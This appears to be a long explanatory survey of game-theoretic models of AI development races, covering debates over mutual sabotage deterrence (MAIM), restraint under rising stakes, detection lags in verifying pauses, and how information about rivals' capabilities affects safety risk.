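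In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. In the calculation above, however, the danger comes from a change in what sabotage can achieve, and faster development would help only if it shortened the period of vulnerability without leading a rival to act at once.

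### The dispute over MAIM

Oscar Delaney points out in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims, which critics have sometimes conflated. They predict that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, and they recommend trying to bring about a world in which the United States and China advance slowly together under such threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about its stability.

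Oscar Delaney's version of the prediction requires China to act and the United States then to back down rather than risk a world war. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the basic threat "just isn't credible", and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to lead to war, compared with how bad it would be to let the rival succeed. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the rival's success would be so bad, since the United States and China are probably only months apart and neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither side can settle the point. If a successful bid has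 only a 30 percent chance of producing dominance, sabotage in the earlier example saves the rival 27 instead of 90, and even a 3 percent chance of war is too high.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the formula, this means that L is zero and the threat deters only if the rival is certain to stop every bid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures against it. These costs make L greater than zero, but they come from hardening and escalation, which could also start a war.

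The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises a broader objection in *Nuclear fallacy*. It argues that if the winner takes everything, states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider defeat worse, and so deterrence will fail. The argument draws on Tan's "suicide region", in which the danger of disaster deters nobody because a state suffers it whoever deploys first. Sabotage is different because it takes the prize away from the state that goes first. With Tan's numbers, going first brings an expected prize of 20 at a cost of 10, so a 50 percent chance of sabotage would remove the motive to do so. States that ignore the danger of catastrophe could therefore still respond to the threat of sabotage.

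A LessWrong post, *The Jackpot Jinx*, makes the more technical claim that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. This cannot be literally true of a model with finitely many players and moves, because every such game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. But there can be no equilibrium if they may not. Suppose a state loses 2 per round by staying ready to sabotage, and loses 100 from a rival's bid if it is unready and 20 if it is ready. If the rival never bids, the state does better by dropping its guard, which gives the rival a reason to bid. In the equilibrium with random choices, the rival bids in 2.5 percent of rounds, which gives a 40 percent chance of at least one bid in 20 rounds. The problem disappears if the rival can see whether the state is ready, because the state will then accept the loss of 2 to prevent the bid. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's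 case for openness about how each side would respond.

Openness also matters to the objection that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well, which Jason Ross Arnold raises in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. He argues that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. David Abecassis fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too short a time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer Abecassis that most projections put it at months to years. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They even consider escalation unavoidable among rational states that take no cooperative measures. This is a large concession, because it means that threats of sabotage do not produce stability by themselves. Stability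 would have to come from the inspections and agreements that Hendrycks and Khoja want to add, which they hope the threats will push states to accept.

Critics also complain that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds beyond which a state would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as one, and argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. But a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas AI research may become autonomous gradually and in secret, so two states could disagree in good faith about whether one of them has crossed the line.

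Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, would instead reduce what a state stands to lose if its rival gets ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. In the game with a breakthrough weapon, the advantage of sabotage falls from 3 to 2.25 if a state would lose 5 instead of 20 when its rival succeeds. Resilience gives a state less reason to strike first, but it also makes the state's threat to sabotage a rival less credible. A country that follows this advice therefore gives up some of the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

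## Whether rising stakes help or hurt restraint

In the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round is worth the same, but AI developers expect later rounds to be worth far more than earlier ones. Rising stakes make restraint harder by increasing the gain from cheating, and easier by increasing what a developer that cheats could lose in later rounds. Which effect is stronger depends on how the stakes grow.

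### Steady growth

If the payoffs start at T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and all four are multiplied by a factor γ after each round, the next round carries a weight of δγ instead of δ from today's point of view. Grim trigger therefore sustains restraint if δγ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5. With constant stakes, developers with a discount factor δ of 0.4 cannot sustain restraint. If the stakes grow by half every round (γ = 1.5), δγ is 0.6, so holding back is worth 7.5 and racing 6.5, and restraint holds. The temptation grows as well, but a developer weighs today's temptation against tomorrow's larger losses. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, describe rising stakes as a way to discipline impatient players. Shrinking stakes have the opposite effect. At a discount factor of 0.8, restraint fails if the stakes fall by more than 37.5 percent per round.

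The formula applies only if δγ is below 1, since otherwise the total payoffs are infinite. It also assumes that exponential growth never stops, which is a strong assumption. With a discount factor of 0.4, joint restraint stops being an equilibrium once the stakes level off. Developers who foresee this have less to lose by racing before then.

The effect also depends on which payoffs grow. Suppose only T grows, because a leader can take over an increasing share of the market. With a discount factor of 0.8, a defector loses 2 in every later round, a total loss worth 8 today. Joint restraint therefore fails once T exceeds 11.

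Growth in P also hurts restraint, because it makes punishment milder. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* examines firms that keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war. If the firms have little spare capacity, they earn more in a price war when demand is high, so growing demand can reduce what a cheat stands to lose. Suppose that from the next round on, R rises from 3 to 6 but P rises from 1 to 5. The payoff from joint restraint doubles, but the loss from each round of punishment falls from 2 to 1. At a discount factor of 0.6, a defector's total loss from punishment falls from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gains today. AI developers could be in this position if they are so short of chips that each would sell all it can produce even in an all-out race.

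### One unusually large round

Now suppose the stakes are m times their normal size this round and normal in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.8, a developer that races gains 2m today and loses 8 later, so restraint fails if m is greater than 4.

The limit is higher if large rounds can happen again, because a defector then also loses the benefit of restraint in future large rounds. If each later round has a 10 percent chance of being large, the developers can sustain restraint up to m = 6. Even at m = 10, they can hold back in normal rounds and race only in large ones, as long as neither treats racing in a large round as a breach.

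*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) applied this reasoning to firms that collude without a formal agreement. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), N firms observe demand in each period and then set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns about N times its usual profit, but it then loses K, the value of all future collusion. Since demand in one period does not affect demand in the next, K is the same in a boom as in a slump, while the gain from undercutting is larger in a boom.

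The firms respond by colluding less. Undercutting is not worthwhile as long as each firm's profit is at most K/(N − 1). With four firms and a K of 60, the limit is 20 each. If a boom would let each firm earn 30 at the monopoly price, they lower the price until each earns 20, and nobody cheats. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. These firms charge the competitive price in large booms, which makes collusion less valuable and lowers K, so they collude in fewer periods. Developers who can speed up a little when the stakes jump may therefore preserve more restraint than those whose agreement allows only a full pause or an all-out race.

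As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that broke out when demand was high, among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions. They acknowledge that economists traditionally associated price wars with recessions, and that one can build models in which recessions cause them.

*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models firms that can anticipate whether demand will rise or fall. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when they have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, they charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising. So a developer's temptation to abandon restraint depends less on the size of the current stakes than on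 how they compare with what it expects later.

A decisive breakthrough in AI might offer a very large prize now and leave little to compete for afterwards, both of which make restraint harder to sustain. Colluding firms can return to high prices after a boom, but AI developers may have no race left to restrain if one of them gains a permanent lead.

### When the end comes closer

Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of another round, but that chance may fall as developers get closer to AGI.

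Suppose the stakes are constant and developers care equally about all rounds they reach. The chance of another round is 90 percent after the first round and falls by ten percentage points each round until it reaches 10 percent, where it stays. From then on nobody holds back, because holding back lowers a developer's payoff in the current round by at least 1, whatever its rival does. Even if holding back let it earn 5 instead of 1 in every later round, the expected gain would be only about 0.44.

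Both developers therefore race from the ninth round on, whatever they did earlier, so restraint unravels from there back to the first round. If the chance of another round had stayed at 90 percent, permanent restraint would have been worth 30 and defection 14. A likely end in later rounds is enough to prevent restraint in the first, even without a known last round.

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which a small change in payoffs decides whether players can sustain restraint. The chance of another round falls gradually towards one half, and R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3. If T is 5, both players race in every round, however slowly the chance falls. If T is 4, sufficiently patient players can sustain restraint. The results differ because the formula gives a threshold of 0.6 when T is 5 and 0.5 when T is 4.

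Growing stakes can compensate for a race that is likely to end sooner. If the stakes double every round, joint restraint can survive as long as the chance of another round settles at 25 percent or higher. How fast the stakes grow relative to how fast the chance of another round falls matters more than either alone.

Unravelling also stops if the last stage has two equilibria, one better for the players than the other. The players can then reward good behaviour with the better equilibrium and punish defection with the worse one. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) showed that in such cases, under weak conditions, a long game with a known end can support nearly all the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

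For example, suppose two developers know that the tenth round is the last. By then, AI will be so dangerous that if either developer races, both suffer an expected loss of 3. The payoffs in that round are T = 2, R = 3, P = −2 and S = −3, which make it a stag hunt. The developers agree to hold back in the tenth round if nobody has raced by then, and to race if somebody has. A developer that races in the ninth round gains 2 and then loses 5 in the tenth. With a discount factor of 0.8, this threat supports restraint in all ten rounds.

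A growing danger can thus help sustain restraint, although a growing chance that the race will end weakens it. But the threat to retaliate by racing is hard to believe. After a defection in the ninth round, both developers would still do better to hold back in the tenth than to carry out the threat and accept a high risk of disaster, and Farrell and Maskin's argument suggests that they would agree to hold back.

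Benoît and Krishna describe a safer final threat. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player gains 3 by defecting, the two players pay into a joint account that will hold 8 at the end. They receive the money only if both name the same way of dividing it. They can plan to split it evenly but give it all to the victim if one of them defects, which would cost the defector 4. Over a long game, the deposit earns enough interest that the initial payment can be tiny. Rival developers could post a similar bond, but it would have to match the temptation to defect in the last round, so a hundredfold increase in the stakes would require a bond a hundred times larger.

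Developers may also be able to show partial restraint. Suppose a small amount of restraint, x, raises a rival's payoff by x but lowers the developer's own payoff by only x². A developer that shows restraint of 0.1 then loses 0.01, and a 10 percent chance that the rival will show the same restraint in the next round is just enough to make up for it. Bernheim and Dasgupta, whose 1995 result Benoît and Krishna include in their synthesis, found that players with such finely graded choices can cooperate to some extent even if the chance of another round falls toward zero, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. Even a chance that halves every round falls slowly enough. The result depends on small departures from restraint bringing very small gains. Such departures are much more tempting in Polborn's model with a high α, where a 1 percent advantage can nearly settle the contest.

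### Starting small

In these examples the stakes grow by themselves, but partners can also raise them on purpose. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who do not know whether they can trust each other. They set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. They start with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. In a sequel, *Starting Small and Commitment*, trustworthy partners can establish cooperation no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

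Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. Compared with racing, it loses 1 if it shows restraint and its rival betrays it, and gains 2 per round if both show restraint. Its discount factor is 0.8. At full stakes, restraint carries an expected loss of 0.95 and an expected gain of 0.5. If the first round is instead a trial at one hundredth of the stakes, with full stakes afterward, the expected loss falls to about 0.01, while the expected gain is still 0.4.

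The calculation assumes that an untrustworthy rival would betray during the trial. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. The summary gives arms-reduction treaties as an example of agreements that countries build up gradually. But a clever cheat might behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Waiting one more round yields R + δγT instead of T + δγP, followed by the same punishment, so a cheat prefers to wait whenever δγ is greater than 0.5. A rival with a discount factor of 0.4 will therefore betray at once if the stakes grow by less than 25 percent per round. If they grow faster, it will wait, and its good behaviour will not show what it will do when growth ends.

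Andreoni and colleagues tested how steeply the stakes should rise. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with 10 units of stakes to divide between the two rounds. In a round with stakes of x, each player got 3x if both cooperated and x if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4x and the other player got nothing. In some sessions, a computer divided the stakes at random. In others, each player proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two proposals.

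In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, players earned most when about a third of the stakes were in the first round and two thirds in the second. Smaller first-round stakes make it safer to cooperate, but if they are too small, a player risks so little by cooperating that the other player learns nothing from it. Players who could choose the division moved towards the best one, and they earned more from it than players who had it assigned by the computer. The researchers suggest that proposing a sensible division may itself signal an intention to cooperate.

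Starting small can also test whether a partner is competent. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large project. AI developers might similarly try out an inspection system on a short pause before relying on it for a long one. However, they control only the scope of such an agreement, not how fast the technology raises the value of breaking it. Even if a pause on minor projects goes well, they may learn little from it about how a pause on their most valuable system would go.

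### The dollar auction

Escalation can also trap players who would rather have stayed out. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay its bid. Suppose one bidder has offered 90 cents and the other 95. The first would lose 90 cents by quitting but break even by winning with a bid of a dollar. The second would then lose 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. The bidders cannot recover their earlier bids, so each compares a small additional payment with the whole prize, and together they may pay far more than the prize is worth.

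Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that players can avoid this trap if they know each other's budgets and think far enough ahead. Suppose the prize is 10, bids are in whole units, and each player can spend at most 25. A player who has already bid 16 would rather raise to 25, and lose 15, than quit and lose 16. The rival cannot beat 25, so the rival should quit once it sees a bid of 16. Likewise, a player who has bid 7 would rather raise to 16, and lose 6, than quit and lose 7. An opening bid of 7 therefore ends the auction with a profit of 3. Escalation happens only if a player miscalculates or misjudges what the rival can spend. Such mistakes are easy to make in a race where investors keep supplying new money.

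An AI developer can step back in ways that a bidder cannot. It can still sell the systems it has built, and although it cannot recover the money it has spent, it can decide not to take a planned risk.

Suppose two developers have cut so many corners that whichever finishes first has only a 20 percent chance of building a safe system. If at least one steps back, the winner has time to raise that chance to 90 percent. If only one steps back, the other wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. Each values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. A developer's expected payoff is then 0.9 if only its rival steps back (T), 0.675 if both do (R), 0.45 if only it does (S) and 0.15 if neither does (P). If its rival keeps racing, a developer triples its payoff by stepping back, but it would prefer that the rival step back instead. This is a game of chicken, so the developers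 may delay dangerously long while each waits for the other to give in.

If the developers place no value on each other's success, S falls to 0 and P to 0.1. With T = 0.9 and R = 0.45, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and neither steps back. A developer that expects its rival to continue should step back only if it values the rival's success at more than an eighth of its own. In this case, a developer keeps racing more because of enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, than because of the money it has already spent. Debt could have a similar effect, though, because a developer that borrowed heavily to build data centres may go bankrupt if it slows down.

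### Where the contest is close

The value of racing also depends on how close the rivals are. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (Hammond, 2025) extends a type of race that Harris and Vickers introduced in 1987. Two players, Maxine and Mina, spend money to push a randomly moving counter in opposite directions. In the simplest version, if Maxine spends at rate a and Mina at rate b, the counter drifts towards Maxine's side at speed (a − b)/(a + b). The player on whose side the counter finally disappears wins the prize, and neither player recovers what she spent. Hammond finds the Markov-perfect equilibria, in which spending depends only on the counter's position.

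Both players spend heavily only around one position, the "battlefield". The percentages below are calculated from Hammond's equations, and one unit of distance is the furthest the counter can drift in one unit of time. When the counter is one unit on Maxine's side, she spends 56 percent as much as she would at the battlefield, and Mina spends 11 percent. At two units, Maxine spends about 10 percent and Mina less than 1 percent. The leader keeps spending for longer, but both largely stop once the outcome is fairly clear.

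The battlefield can be anywhere on the line, since no position is special in itself. The players fight at a particular point because each expects the other to fight there. AI developers might race hardest towards a milestone such as fully automated AI research partly because they all believe it will decide the contest, whether or not it would.

The equilibria are fragile because if one player values the prize more, the other expects to be outspent and becomes discouraged. In the continuous version, such an equilibrium exists only if the prizes are exactly equal, while versions with separate turns can tolerate slight inequality. A race between well-matched rivals might therefore calm down if one of them clearly valued winning more.

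For developers trying to hold back, reaching the battlefield is like reaching an unusually large round, because much depends on today's effort and little will be left to compete for later. The model can suggest when an agreement between developers will come under the greatest strain. It can't be used to predict whether the agreement will hold, because Hammond's players face no shared danger and their strategies don't allow for promises.

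### What one would have to measure

Restraint depends on how much more developers would earn in later rounds if they all held back than if they all raced (R − P), compared with what one of them would gain by racing alone today (T − R). AI revenue measures neither difference, only how fast the market is growing while developers race. If prices fall so fast that developers make little profit despite growing sales, P is low. Punishment would then hurt little more than the present race does, but joint restraint would be worth a great deal. If chip shortages keep profits high even in a race, revenue growth may not strengthen the threat of punishment at all.

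How much developers value later profits depends partly on their finances. *Cyclical Markups* notes that firms worry less about future punishment when rates of return rise or when they expect poor sales. Similarly, an AI company that could fail within a year has little reason to fear retaliation three years from now. It would therefore help to know what return AI investors demand and how soon each developer must raise more money.

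Forecasts of AGI would be more useful here if they gave a probability for each year. A constant 20 percent chance of arrival each year can have the same median date as a chance that starts at 5 percent and climbs to 90 percent. With constant stakes and otherwise patient developers, restraint can last until AGI arrives in the first case, but it can unravel from the start in the second. Restraint depends on the developers' own beliefs about these chances, and on whether they expect profits to grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking chance of another round.

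Past behaviour could show how strongly developers react to close competition. If they shorten safety tests when a rival's model catches up and lengthen them when they are well ahead, that would suggest that close competition weakens restraint. Delays would be especially informative. When one developer postpones a model and its rivals do not, its lost profit is an estimate of P − S, and its rivals' added profit is an estimate of T − P.

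## Whether a broken promise can be seen and answered in time

Grim trigger can sustain restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at a discount factor of δ = 0.8, but that calculation assumes each developer sees its rival's move after a single round. If detection takes k rounds, a defector earns T = 5 in each of them before punishment starts, and restraint holds only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. Restraint can therefore survive a delay of three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

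AI developers can hide a lot because they build and use new systems internally before releasing them. The delay between internal capability and public release is a detection lag, the time it takes a player to discover that its rival has changed course.

### How far a secret lead can grow

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new system becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag L. Two equally advanced firms have agreed to keep pace with the safety threshold, which moves at speed g. A firm that secretly races advances at speed 1 instead, so it builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it can go no faster than 1, so the lead lasts until disaster strikes.

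Whether a firm gains by breaking its promise to pace depends on the danger. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading system is above the safety threshold. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing beats pacing even when the rival responds at once, so pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. If λ is at least (1 − g)α, a firm would rather pace even if its rival never responded, so pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. Between these values, pacing is an equilibrium only if the rival's response lag, L, is no longer than a critical lag, L* (Fudenberg and Koh, Proposition 4).

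Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3, so the intermediate range runs from 0.5 to 1. Each firm's initial profit is 1, and payoffs are counted from the moment a secretly built system would go on sale.

Pacing forever pays 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

If a firm cheats, its expected discounted profit shrinks at rate a = r − α + βg + λ while the rival still paces, and at the faster rate b = r − α + β + λ once the rival races.

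Cheating pays 1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b).

At a hazard of 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Cheating yields 0.345 if the rival responds at once and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. This payoff equals the 0.4 from pacing when e^(−2.4L) = (0.417 − 0.4)/(0.417 − 0.345), which is 0.232 with unrounded inputs, so the break-even lag L* is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, a is 2.1 and b is 2.6. The same steps give e^(−2.1L) = 0.832, so L* is only about 0.09.

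| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L*) | Secret lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

If the technology is more dangerous, cooperation can survive a longer delay in detecting and answering a broken promise, because the firm that cheats is also exposed to the danger it creates. When the danger is moderate, the firms need much better information about each other.

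These numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate real lags. Even the length of a time unit is unspecified. If firms discount profits at 30 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit makes the unit ten years, and the limit of 0.61 units is about six years. If their profits nearly triple each year while both race, the unit is one year, and the limit is about seven months.

The threat behind the bargain is credible because, as Fudenberg and Koh show, a firm in the intermediate range that discovers cheating does best to race, whatever it believes about the rival's still-hidden work. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every detection lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

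Relaxing two of the model's assumptions about hidden systems would have opposite effects. The model assumes that a system can do no harm before its release. If it could, a cheat would face the danger before earning anything, and cheating would be less attractive. The model also caps the speed of development. If hidden systems helped build their successors, the secret lead could grow faster than L(1 − g), and L* would be shorter.

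Fudenberg and Koh point out that external evaluators who work inside a company and report on unreleased systems would shorten the lag. The rival must also be able to act on what it learns. If it needs 0.3 time units to return its own development to full speed, a limit of 0.61 leaves only 0.31 for detection.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause by two leading powers. Its example is a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries continue safety research during the pause, and the lower risk of catastrophe could make verification worthwhile. Each would still gain by advancing secretly, but cheaper monitoring and a faster response can make cooperation last longer.

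### The wish to stop second

By contrast, a developer that keeps its promise to stop needs its rival to notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from using what exists, so it ends once both have stopped. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay, at a rate of ω per unit of time, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

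In the main numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate 0.25. If both firms stop now, each gets a total discounted profit of 10 times its current profit per unit of time. If both race forever, each gets about 1.18 times that current profit. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 times.

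A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. In this example, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the rival's average lag in noticing is shorter than 15 time units. At that lag, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing in time, but joint safety is worth so much more than a race that this chance is enough. With a longer average lag, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although the firms may also manage to stop together.

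With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided each knows that the other is rational. They may not stop promptly, because each may hold out in the hope that the other stops first. The firm that stops second ends up ahead, because it keeps developing until it learns that the other has stopped. If the average lag is 2, a firm gets 5.45 by stopping second and 3.24 by stopping first, though both would do better to stop together at once.

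Faster news shrinks this advantage. At an average lag of 0.1, the gain from stopping second rather than first falls from 2.2 to 0.6, but each unit of joint delay still lowers the firms' payoffs by as much as before, so neither will wait long for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under conditions this example meets, the expected overshoot (how far the firms develop beyond the point at which they would stop with perfect information) shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag once detection is fast enough.

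The argument depends on a firm's decision to stop being permanent. If the firm could start again, its rival could not treat the stop as final, and threats to resume could support either earlier stopping or longer races.

### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a rational developer that believes the danger is negligible would behave the same way.

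The outcome depends on trust, the probability p that a firm assigns to its rival being an ordinary, rational type. With the numbers above and an average lag of 2, there are three zones:

| Trust in the rival | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

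In the middle zone, a firm will stop at an agreed moment if it expects a rational rival to stop then too, but it will not stop first. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be too likely to keep racing. When trust is 50 percent, two rational firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

Faster detection can do harm in some zones. This example compares four plans for two firms with a trust of 8.3 percent (odds of 0.09), using payoffs calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

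| Average lag | Stop at the agreed moment, as a rational rival would | Race on, and stop once the rival is seen to have stopped | Stop first, and hope that a rational rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At an average lag of 4, a firm stops at the agreed time, because racing until it learns whether its rival has stopped would be too dangerous. At a lag of 1, it does better to keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a lag of about 0.56 or less. For these firms, reducing the average lag from 4 to 1 would eliminate the only equilibrium in which they stop.

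Even very fast detection only partly reduces the risk that firms race forever. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the probability that two rational firms do so is about 90 percent at a detection lag of 0.5, and still about 30 percent when detection is nearly instant. If trust is below about 5 percent, no speed of detection makes it worthwhile to go first.

The reversal is real, but in this example it affects only firms whose trust lies between about 7 and 12 percent. For firms with more trust, going first becomes worthwhile before the temptation to wait can undo an agreed stop. The result is therefore a weak argument against monitoring in general, and it better supports building trust alongside monitoring, for example by finding out whether a rival accepts that the danger exists.

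### Knowing a rival's strength

Other models seem to contradict the case for openness. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information", in which teams that know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. Their formulas can be applied to two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and whose enmity is 1, meaning that each considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The probability of disaster is then zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

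A team that knows neither team's capability has no reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often. With lower enmity, private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with public.

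*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model by adding luck. The state with the higher score (capability minus safety) is more likely to win, but not certain to. A parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

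Public knowledge then has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above about 6, and safer if m is lower. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge therefore applies mainly to races in which a slight lead is enough to win. Races are still safest when states do not know even their own capability, but it is hard to see how AI developers could remain that ignorant.

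Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with past races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the satellite race by revealing a close rival, and the United States put its own delayed satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and set off no race among its rivals. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the missile and satellite races are better evidence about speed than about safety.

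Differences in what the players learn and when explain the apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side learns how strong its rival is before choosing its safety level once, and it cannot respond to what the rival then does. It can use the information only to judge whether cutting corners is likely to win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each side sees what its rival does during play and can respond, so a firm tempted to cheat has to consider what its rival will do next.

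In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two developers know they are exactly level, their safety falls to zero. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two level firms can pace for as long as they like if the hazard is high enough and the lag short enough. These firms know as much about each other's strength as Armstrong's developers do, but neither can cut corners for long without the other responding.

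One inspection often reveals both how strong a rival is and what it has done. Sputnik was a sign of Soviet strength and a move that the United States could see and answer. Two measurements of a developer's best internal system, taken six months apart, show how good it is and how fast it has advanced. Secrecy is not an easy solution, since Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

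An evaluator could confirm that each developer has stayed below an agreed limit, and quickly report any breach, without publishing how the two developers compare. Publishing detailed scores is riskier when no agreement exists, because two close rivals would learn how small a cut in safety might be enough to win.

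## What changes when new moves keep appearing

Inspectors can look only for the kinds of cheating someone has thought of. Most race models avoid this problem by fixing the moves at the start. In *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), for example, new developers join the race at random times, but they all choose from the same menu in every round: whether to cooperate, how much of their computing power to commit, and whether to share information.

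A single new strategy can overturn an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, grim trigger sustains restraint if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Suppose the developers discover a hidden way to accelerate that pays 9 instead of 5 against a rival that holds back. The threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. For developers with a discount factor of 0.6, restraint is still worth 7.5, but cheating is now worth 10.5 instead of 6.5, so grim trigger no longer sustains restraint.

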